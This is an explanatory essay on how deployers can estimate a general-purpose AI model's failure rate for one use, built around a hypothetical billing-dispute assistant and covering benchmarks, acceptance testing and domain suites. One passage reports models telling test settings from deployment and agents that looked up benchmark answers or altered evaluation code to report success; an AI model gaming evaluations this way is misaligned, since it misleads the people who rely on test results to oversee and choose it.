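# Can Developers of General-Purpose AI Models Tell Deployers How Reliable a Model Will Be in Their Use?

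## What it means to estimate reliability for one use

A general-purpose AI model, today usually a large language model, can do many kinds of task without separate training for each. Its *developer* is the organisation that trains it and supplies it to others, and a *deployer* is an organisation that puts it to a particular use, often inside a product of its own. A telephone company that wants a chatbot for its customers is a typical deployer. It pays a developer for access to a model, writes instructions for the model, connects it to the company's documents and customer records, and then has to decide whether the chatbot is fit for customers to use.

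That decision depends on what fraction of the chatbot's conversations will go wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute over an airline chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The case shows that such errors happen, but not how often that chatbot made them. Calculating a rate requires both the number of incidents and the amount of use, which operators seldom publish.

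Software engineers have worked on the same problem since the early 1970s. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts this to language models by replacing the period with a number of future tasks. To apply either definition, the user has to specify some details, mainly what counts as a failure and which environment is meant, and this is much of the work of estimating reliability for one use.

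### An assistant for billing disputes

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, specifies what would be estimated for an imaginary customer-support assistant. The assistant reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents. It answers questions about bills and can recommend that a member of staff take over (an escalation), but it cannot change anything in the account. The unit of assessment is one conversation, which begins with a new billing dispute and ends when the assistant answers adequately or escalates, the customer leaves, or the conversation reaches a preset length. Zhao grades failures by severity. Serious failures, those at level 3 and above, might include giving materially wrong advice about the bill, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the dispute is settled.

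The deployer accepts the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. An *upper confidence bound* is a limit calculated from test results by a method that sets the limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The 2.5% threshold is hypothetical and is not recommended by Zhao or based on any company's data.

A *reliability claim* states, with a given level of confidence, that the failure rate in a named use is below a given level. It applies to a *service configuration*, which is the model version together with the instructions, retrieved documents, tools, filters and settings that shape the output. A configuration's reliability can differ greatly from that of the model alone. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned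 how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, but this rose to 88 when a checking program sent faulty plans back for revision. A developer who tested only the model would therefore measure a 40% success rate, although users of the finished product would get 88%. A configuration can also be less reliable than the model alone, for instance if the deployer's document store is out of date. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that evidence counts only for the exact configuration that goes live, and that changing a prompt, tool or policy calls for retesting whatever the change affects.

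### Failure, and the procedure that judges it

A *failure* is an outcome that does not meet the deployer's stated requirement for one case. Lyu says a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program no longer delivers the expected service. That definition works well for a crash, but badly when a customer receives a confident, wrong explanation of a late fee and pays it without noticing the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as "the developer or user" intends, but the two can intend different things. A developer may regard a cautious refusal as correct behaviour, while the deployer sees a customer whose question went unanswered. An estimate of reliability for one use must therefore count failures by the deployer's requirement.

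A model's measured reliability can depend heavily on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts, scored under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the middle one adds cases where the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest adds gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Google's Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. A buyer who compared the two models' failure rates without knowing which definition was used could easily choose the wrong one.

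A person or program must then decide whether each conversation was a failure. Engineers call this judging procedure the oracle. Experts who read transcripts supply *human labels*, which are trusted judgements of single cases. An *automated judge* is a program or second model that scores outputs cheaply but with some error. The judgement is separate from the failure itself. Zhao notes that human raters disagree and that model judges can favour longer answers or their own. A new scoring guide can therefore change the measured failure rate even if the assistant hasn't changed, so Zhao would give the guide and the judge their own version numbers.

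### The operational profile and the failure rate

The *operational profile* lists the kinds of request a deployment receives and how often each occurs. The *failure rate* is the probability that a case drawn from that profile ends in failure:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here *P(x)* is the share of requests that are of kind *x*. For conventional programs, *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) sets *F(x)* to 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it does not, because such a program does the same thing every time. A language model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, and a harmless change of wording can have the same effect. For a language model, *F(x)* is therefore the probability of failure, taken over the wordings that customers use.

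Some invented figures show the formula at work. Two companies run the same assistant, with the same weaknesses.

| Kind of dispute | Chance of a serious failure | Share at company A | Share at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 1% | 70% | 60% |
| Late fee | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| Cancelled contract | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| **Failure rate** | | **2.2%** | **4.1%** |

Company A is under the 2.5% threshold and company B is well over it, though their software is identical. This difference is the core of Zhao's argument that reliability is specific to a user, meaning a population of customers with its own requirements and habits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, already call it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. Zhao also gives an example with real scores,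 in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A use that drew nine tenths of its tasks from the easier test and the rest from the harder one would have a failure rate of about 13%, compared with about 41% if the proportions were reversed.

With this formula, a developer could also publish *F* for standard kinds of request, and each deployer could supply its own *P*. This would be better than a single average score, but it works only to the extent that *F* stays the same across deployments. *F* depends on the deployer's instructions and documents and on how its customers write.

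If a model fails seriously in 2.5% of billing conversations, a company with 10,000 of these conversations a month should expect about 250 serious failures. If failures are independent, the chance of no serious failures in *N* conversations is (1 − failure rate)^*N*, which is about 36% for 40 conversations at this rate.

### What a failure rate leaves out

Capability is what a model can do on selected tasks under a given scoring procedure. A model may solve hard problems in tax law and still misread one bill in thirty. Safety, as Zhao uses the word, is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. Frequent harmless errors make a service unreliable but not dangerous. Attackers do not draw requests from the operational profile. An attacker who discovers a wording that comes up once in 100,000 ordinary conversations can use it every time.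 So a low failure rate does not by itself establish that a service is safe or secure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as more than a rate. It includes consistency, predictability and limits on the severity of failures, because accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails equally often at random. If the assistant fails only on cancelled contracts, the company can send those requests to staff, but if the failures are random it cannot tell which requests to send. Reporting the failure rate for each kind of request provides part of this information, though it does not make random failures easier to predict. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper finds that reliability in this wider sense has improved noticeably more slowly than capability.

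### Finding faults and estimating how often they strike

Testers have two aims. In fault-finding (or debug) testing, they look for inputs that break the system so that someone can repair it. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether the evidence supports a stated claim about its failures. The two kinds of testing need different test cases, and results from one can't substitute for results from the other.

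In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, E. N. Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that strikes every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore fix a hundred bugs and barely reduce the failures its customers see. Turning a list of faults into a failure rate requires usage data, which few public data sets include. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2020) calls the IBM data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that record usage (IBM charged by machine use).

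Testing to find faults is still useful. Frankl and colleagues compare it with testing on representative cases in a simple model. A program has one faulty region, which each ordinary request hits with probability *q* and each test case chosen to find faults hits with probability *d*. The first hit leads to a repair. After *T* tests, the expected failure rate is *q*(1 − *d*)^*T* with chosen cases and *q*(1 − *q*)^*T* with representative ones, so chosen cases improve the program more whenever *d* exceeds *q*. If a fault affects one request in 1,000 and the tester's chosen cases hit it one time in five, twenty chosen cases reduce the expected failure rate to about 1% of its original value, while twenty representative cases reduce it only to about 98%. But before the repair, the chosen cases fail 20% of the time, which is 200 times the rate that customers experience.

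Developers often publish figures that come from cases they selected. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, OpenAI describes tests built around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The card also includes an evaluation with prompts representative of ChatGPT use. This is closer to acceptance testing, but it tests the model for ChatGPT's users rather than for a telephone company's customers.

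A tester can sample risky kinds of request more heavily and still estimate reliability for one use by weighting the results for each kind by that kind's share of the operational profile. The weights correct for known differences in frequency, but they cannot account for kinds of request that nobody tested.

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe an acceptance test that lets a customer check a supplier's reliability claim. The two sides agree on an operational profile, draw test runs from it at random, and accept or reject the software based on how failures accumulate. This works only if both sides know what the software will be used for, and the developer of a general-purpose model, who sells to thousands of deployers, usually doesn't know how each will use it.

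### Estimate, bound, guarantee and promise

Suppose the telephone company runs its acceptance test and estimates that 1.8% of conversations end in a serious failure. (The figures are Zhao's and, again, purely illustrative.) This *point estimate*, the single best guess from the data, is below 2.5%, but it isn't enough to justify a launch because a finite sample can have unusually few failures by chance. The claim requires the 95% upper confidence bound to be below 2.5%. The bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. The test was too small to establish whether the true rate is above or below 2.5%.

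The 95% means that, over many such assessments, at most one in twenty would produce a bound below the true rate, provided that the test cases match the operational profile, the judge is accurate and the cases are independent. If the judge is biased, adding cases tightens the bound without making it more correct. Even under good conditions, the bound can be well above the best estimate. In a worked example by Musa and Ackerman, 98 observed failures gave a best estimate of 0.85 failures per hour of computing time and a 95% limit of 1.47. Zhao presents the full scheme for language models as a research agenda, which still lacks empirical validation as a whole.

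A *statistical guarantee* goes further than a bound because it includes a rule for running the service. For example, the assistant might hand a conversation to staff whenever a measure of its uncertainty passes a threshold, which is chosen from labelled cases so that failures stay below a limit. The guarantee is that failures will also stay below that limit in future cases that resemble the labelled ones, but the assistant may have to hand most conversations to staff to achieve this.

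A developer can make a *contractual promise*, such as a *warranty* (a promise of performance with a stated remedy), without having run any tests. It can also decline to promise anything, even with excellent evidence.

### Escalations, abandoned conversations and poor tone

The definitions become less clear when someone has to score real transcripts. Suppose an assistant passes a simple question about a duplicate charge to a member of staff, although the answer was in its documents. Pan and colleagues count escalation as a success when the system has detected that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, but here it had no such reason. The escalation doesn't fit Zhao's list of serious failures either: the customer received no wrong advice, no private data leaked, and nobody falsely reported a settlement. Needless escalations therefore don't count against the 2.5% claim, however many there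 are, and an assistant that escalated every conversation would have a perfect record while doing no useful work. A deployer that wants useful work from the assistant also needs a claim about the share of disputes it resolves itself.

Abandoned conversations are harder to score because the customer may have left satisfied, given up, or accepted a wrong answer that looked right. Zhao asks only that the claim specify in advance how to score them. Leaving them out can understate the failure rate. Suppose customers abandoned 200 of 1,000 conversations, and the other 800 included 18 serious failures, a rate of 2.25%. If a reviewer then reads the 200 and finds materially wrong advice in 12 of them, the rate rises to 30 in 1,000, or 3%, and even the point estimate is now above the threshold.

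A correct answer in a poor tone would normally fall below level 3. Zhao thinks that an awkward phrase and materially wrong advice should not automatically receive the same treatment, and that the milder grades should stay visible in the results. But acceptable tone depends partly on what the deployer requires. A company whose billing disputes often involve the accounts of customers who have died might reasonably rate a flippant reply as serious, which would raise its measured failure rate. Two careful reviewers may well disagree about tone, so the company would also need worked examples of what counts as level 3 before any reviewer, human or automated, began to score.

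## Why general evaluation scores do not carry over to one deployment

Before running its own tests, the telephone company can look up the model's scores on public *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers publish these scores for free for most new models. But a model that gets 97% of a benchmark right may fail in many more than 3% of billing conversations, or in fewer. The company's customers need help with a different mix of tasks and word their requests in their own way. The model also runs in a different service configuration, and an answer that a benchmark would mark as correct may not be good enough for the company.

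### A different mix of tasks

The effect of the mix can be calculated exactly. Let *B(x)* be the share of benchmark tasks that are of kind *x*. As before, *P(x)* is the share of that kind in the deployment and *F(x)* is the probability of failure on it. The relative frequency *w(x)* = *P(x)*/*B(x)* is then the number of times more common a kind of task is in use than on the benchmark. Writing E for an average over the benchmark's tasks, the deployment's failure rate is

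$$\sum_x P(x)F(x) = \sum_x B(x)\,w(x)\,F(x) = \mathrm{E}_B[wF]$$

and the benchmark's failure rate is E[*F*]. Because the shares *P(x)* add up to 1, *w* has an average of 1 over the benchmark. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore gives

$$\text{deployment error} - \text{benchmark error} = \mathrm{E}_B[wF] - \mathrm{E}_B[w]\,\mathrm{E}_B[F] = \mathrm{Cov}_B(w, F)$$

This is the covariance between a task's relative frequency and its error rate, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. A benchmark understates the error rate for a deployer whose customers bring more of the tasks the model handles badly, and overstates it for one whose customers bring more of the tasks it handles well. If the model were equally reliable at every task, the difference would be zero for any mix. The formula assumes that the benchmark includes every kind of task the deployment receives, and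 that *F* is the same in both. Differences in wording, configuration and scoring break the second assumption.

GPT-4o's two reading-comprehension scores, mentioned earlier, show how the formula works. A benchmark that took half its questions from each test would give a score of 73.1%. As an illustration, the model would succeed on 87.3% of tasks in a deployment with 90% easier tasks and 10% harder ones, and on 58.8% in a deployment with 10% easier tasks and 90% harder ones. In the second deployment, the harder tasks are 1.8 times as common as on the benchmark and the easier ones 0.2 times as common. The covariance of these two ratios with the error rates, 44.8% on harder tasks and 9.1% on easier ones, is 14.3 percentage points, which equals the drop from 73.1% to 58.8%.

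*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), builds an economic theory on this effect. "Jagged" means that a model's performance is uneven across tasks, even ones that look alike. The paper's central result is that deployment loss exceeds benchmark loss exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are the ones the system handles worst. This is the same as the covariance result, provided that "most" means most compared with the tasks' share of the benchmark. For example, cancelled contracts could be both a company's most common dispute and the hardest for the model, but if they made up an even larger share of the benchmark, the benchmark would still not be too optimistic.

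According to Gans, the same effect should guide decisions about when to roll a system out, whether to audit one's own task mix first, where to spend money on reliability and when to check outputs after launch. A public benchmark can understate the value of a targeted fix. In the invented example of companies A and B, halving the failure rate on cancelled contracts from 20% to 10% would lower company B's overall failure rate from 4.1% to 2.6%. The same fix would raise a benchmark score by only 0.1 percentage points if such contracts made up 1% of the benchmark's tasks.

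*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, explains the mechanism with a model that places all tasks along a line. The AI model has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Within a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error averages *X*/6. Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge, one 2 metres long and the other 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long one, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

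If the known points lie at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that gave every gap equal weight would therefore understate users' average error by half. A company that adopted every system whose benchmark error was within its tolerance would lose on those whose benchmark error was more than half the tolerance. Adding known points makes the model better everywhere, but users' average error is still twice the benchmark error. This may help explain why users still meet surprising failures in models with excellent scores.

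The factor of two comes from the assumptions, though, not from data about any actual model. It holds only if users' tasks are spread evenly along the line and the benchmark counts each gap once. Many benchmark designers deliberately collect hard or unusual tasks. Gans treats BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, as a test of rare and difficult cases. A model's score on such a benchmark may well be lower than its success rate with ordinary customers. Without usage data, a deployer can't tell whether a benchmark score overstates or understates how reliable the model will be for their users.

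An overall accuracy score can hide large differences between groups. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Before most companies had deployed a language model, Burnell and colleagues asked evaluators to break scores down by the features that affect performance, and to release the result for every test item so that others could regroup the results. They cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

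Gans likewise wants providers to report performance by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. For benchmarks without usage data, the January version suggests publishing at least a measure of spread, such as the score on the worst tenth of task categories. Rankings based on prompts from the public, such as those on the website Chatbot Arena, come closer to real use, but they reflect the mix of tasks that the website's visitors submit.

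OpenAI both develops and deploys the coding agents it uses in its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how these agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps, perform in that work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate was 35%. OpenAI also estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

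The 46% covers one band of task length. The 79% and 25% cover kinds of work and may include tasks of other lengths, so they are not necessarily components of the 46%. Even so, a team that only wrote serving code would need to step in on about three tasks in four, and a team that only monitored training runs would need to step in on about one in five. Neither team could have worked out its own rate from the 46%.

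### Different wording of the same task

A benchmark question about a late fee would probably name the fee, the date and the policy, while a customer might write "why am I paying extra again" and attach nothing. Gans assumes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but does not measure how often this happens.

Measuring it requires several attempts at each task, and there are two common ways to summarise them. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If the model succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and separate attempts at the same task are independent, then

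$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1-(1-p_i)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \text{average of } p_i^{\,k}$$

Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can run several attempts and keep the one that works. A customer with a billing dispute usually gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right, so pass^*k* is more relevant to the telephone company. It depends on how failures are distributed over tasks as well as on their average frequency. Three models with the same average success of 95% can differ widely over eight attempts:

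| How the 95% average arises | All eight attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 95% of the time | 66% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, the rest 90% of the time | 72% |
| 95% of tasks always succeed, 5% never do | 95% |

All three models would fail in 5% of the company's conversations, so pass^*k* can't replace the failure rate. Pass^*k* adds information when the same request recurs, or when every step of a long job must succeed. A low pass^*k* with a high average success rate also indicates that failures are spread across many tasks rather than confined to a few.

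*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to 18 models from leading providers. Its benchmark has 544 prompts, some with images, in families of four. Each family is built from one seed prompt that is easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four. But when they had to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and closely related variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once and every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

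This is the closest available evidence on wording, but it doesn't isolate wording's effect, because the consistency score combines repetition with variation and repetition alone lowers it. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four attempts in a row right 89% of the time. Much of the drop among the best models could therefore come from random errors.

The prompts are also a poor sample of what customers ask, because Kelly and colleagues chose ones on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, had already listed counting objects in an image among the simple tasks that leading systems struggle with. An assistant that reads only text would avoid these visual failures, but one that accepts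 photographs of paper bills might not. The telephone company could still use the same method on its own assistant by taking a few hundred real questions, writing each in four ways that customers might use, and recording both the average and the consistent success rate.

### A different service configuration

A benchmark score also depends on the instructions, tools and limits that the evaluators gave the model, as the block-planning experiment with GPT-4 showed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects more recent cases. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. When a time limit cut attempts short, small gains in efficiency made a large difference to the score. Some agents received conflicting instructions from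 the benchmark, the program around the model and the model's developer.

The telephone company will have its own such problems. Its tools may be better or worse than the evaluators', and it may allow the model less computing time per answer to save money. So a difference in configuration, like a difference in mix, can raise or lower the failure rate.

τ-Bench Airline, a public benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, resembles the billing assistant fairly closely. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the benchmark understate the best agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. They also found specific weaknesses, not visible in the score, that would probably cause catastrophic failures in deployment. Elsewhere, they cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An airline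 that relied on the benchmark would have underestimated how often the agents complete tasks and known little about how badly they can fail.

Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They worry that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. That concern has little to do with billing disputes, but loopholes are a problem for ordinary scores too. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online, and others that altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. The telephone company's assistant would have no answer key to find when helping customers, so success of this kind would disappear in deployment.

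### A different standard of success

Even if the company could reproduce the benchmark's tasks and configuration, it might judge the answers differently. SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, gives a model real software problems and runs automated tests on its solutions. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and others, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the tests.

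The effect on a score is easy to write down. If a benchmark passes a share *s* of answers, the deployer would accept a share *a* of those passes, and the deployer would also accept a share *b* of the answers that the benchmark failed, then

$$\text{success by the deployer's standard} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

If a model scores 80%, but only half of its passing answers and none of its failing ones are acceptable, its success rate falls to 40%. A strict grader has the opposite effect, because many of the answers it fails are acceptable, which makes *b* large. Kirgis and colleagues report that CORE-Bench underestimated Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by 17% because its tolerance for numerical answers was too narrow. To estimate *a* and *b*, the telephone company would have to read a sample of the answers that the benchmark passed and a sample of those it failed. It can do this only if someone has published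 the answers as well as the score.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines 28 deployments in which success on the usual measures did not match usefulness in practice. In one, a hospital system for detecting sepsis did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. In another, code generators with high benchmark scores introduced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. These cases show that the problem occurs in several fields. They can't show how common it is, because Mondal and Bhardwaj set out to document the problem rather than sample deployments at random, and because some of the systems, including the one for sepsis, were conventional prediction models rather than general-purpose models.

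Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to adopt a different standard and measure whether using a system improves people's ability to reach their goals over time, including what they can do later without it. This makes sense for a tutoring program, since a student may finish an exercise with help and learn nothing from it. For billing disputes, a comparable measure might be whether the customer's next bill is correct and the customer understands it. That would take months of follow-up and a comparison group without the assistant, so a company might reasonably judge single conversations instead. But an assistant with a low failure rate per conversation could still leave disputes unresolved.

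### Choosing candidates with general scores

General scores are still useful, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this regularity to place models and benchmarks on a common scale, even when no two models were tested on all the same benchmarks. To check whether optimising for particular benchmarks distorts the results, it compares nine benchmarks that developers optimise for with ten that they don't, and finds no statistically significant effect (the *p*-values averaged 0.22). However, a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a moderate distortion.

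If general scores reflect a broad ability that billing conversations also require, then the telephone company should prefer a model with a high score to one with a low score until it has better evidence. A company with twenty models to choose from can save a lot of work by dropping most of them and testing three or four properly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* accepts benchmark scores for comparing and ranking models, though it objects to using them as reliability figures.

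But a correlation across models does not determine the failure rate of any one of them. The invented figures below show three models at two companies.

| Model | General score | Failure rate at company C | Failure rate at company D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Second | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Third | 96% | 1% | 3% |

The general score has a correlation of −1 with the failure rate at both companies, but every model fails three times as often at company D as at company C. If both companies require a failure rate below 2.5%, company C can use the third model, while company D can't use any of them. The score ranks the models correctly at both companies, but to estimate failure rates from it, each company needs measured failure rates for at least some models in its own service.

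Real correlations are also imperfect. Suppose failure rates in the company's use had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across models and a correlation of strength 0.9 with general scores. A straight-line prediction from the score would typically be off by 3 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.3 points. That error is small enough to distinguish a model that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 12% of the time, but too large to establish that a failure rate is below 2.5%.

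The ranking is least dependable among the top models, which are the ones the company has to choose between. A correlation looks strong when the sample includes very weak and very strong models, but the best few may differ by only a point or two, and a small difference in how well they handle billing disputes can reverse their order. Gans derives such a reversal in a theoretical model where one provider's system has a lower average error than a rival's but makes more very large errors. If large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones, the system with the lower average error is better for buyers with little at stake, while the rival's is better for buyers with a lot at stake. A telephone company could therefore be right to choose the system with the lower general score.

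## Test suites built for one domain

A *domain suite* is a set of test cases from one field of work, such as medicine or finance, with scoring rules written by experts in that field. Like a general benchmark, it lets anyone compare models on the same tasks. But its mix of tasks and its standard of success are closer to those of a deployment in that field, which reduces two of the problems with general scores.

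Even a domain suite isn't a sample of one deployer's cases. A suite for customer support might include billing disputes from a dozen companies, but it wouldn't match the proportion of a particular telephone company's cases that involve cancelled contracts, or include that company's policy documents or tools. Sharing a suite saves money because one organisation pays the experts and every deployer in the field can use the results.

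### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to expose models' weaknesses. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the answers, and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against those that apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

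A model with a good average score on HealthBench can still give bad answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which concentrates on clinicians' questions. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that it has 525 cases. In each case the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician, and a grader applies criteria that physicians wrote for that case. Each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points. The final score runs from 0 to 100 and includes a deduction for long answers, which might otherwise score higher just by covering more. In September Vellum, a software company, listed scores of 63.4 for OpenAI's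 GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's score measures the share of points its answers earned, so it doesn't mean that Astra fails 37% of the time. An answer that earns 63% of the points could be safe and useful, while one that earns 90% could still recommend a dangerous dose. The cases are also harder than ordinary work. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third come from physicians' deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, and that the suite over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Physicians' answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access.

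GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for doctors. In OpenAI's tests of that product, however, physicians rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. A model can therefore score 59 on one test and have a failure rate of 0.4% on another that uses different conversations and a different standard.

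HealthBench Professional scores can be used to compare models and configurations. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 outside the clinicians' product, so the product's configuration seems to add about 11 points on these cases. But OpenAI built both the product and the benchmark, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* raises the question of how much of the difference comes from the product and how much from the benchmark. A hospital could use the scores to shortlist models for testing, but not to claim that fewer than 2% of its doctors' questions will get a dangerous answer.

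### GDPval and EuroExec

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work more broadly, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, which OpenAI has released, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

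Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a later, independent version, gives each model an Elo rating, which is used in chess to estimate how often one player will beat another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The ratings are relative, so they could stay the same even if every model made half as many mistakes.

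GDPval supports claims about preference, for example that experts rate a model's work at least as highly as a professional's in about half of cases. It doesn't provide a failure rate, because the losing document may be acceptable and the winning one may contain a serious error. GDPval also states the whole task at the start and leaves out work that involves personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, all of which a billing assistant deals with.

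*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring failure. It was written at Sovrano AI, which developed none of the models tested. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, 74 of them in finance, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Two experts graded every answer. A model solved a question if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%.

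By this standard Fable 5 failed on 43.1% of the questions. But the experts had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average, so an executive's everyday questions might produce a much lower failure rate. Experts' answers to 33 of the questions had a solve rate of 92.4%, but this is an imperfect comparison because the people who wrote those answers had also written the questions and the checklists.

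### Building a suite for billing disputes

None of these results could establish that the billing assistant's rate of serious failures is below 2.5%, so the telephone company has to build its own test suite. It can start with a random sample of real disputes from a recent period, such as the last three months, including those that customers abandoned. Before launch, these disputes are conversations with staff, so the company can reuse only the customer's opening message and the account data. A person or another model has to play the customer after that, because the customer's later messages depend on the assistant's answers.

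The company should keep the easy cases. Benchmark builders often remove them because they don't help distinguish strong models. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, excludes cases where answers from three leading models met more than half of the criteria. That makes sense for ranking models, but it would inflate an estimate of a failure rate. If the assistant fails seriously in 25 of 1,000 disputes and the company drops 600 that the assistant handles correctly, the failure rate on the remaining 400 is 6.25% instead of 2.5%.

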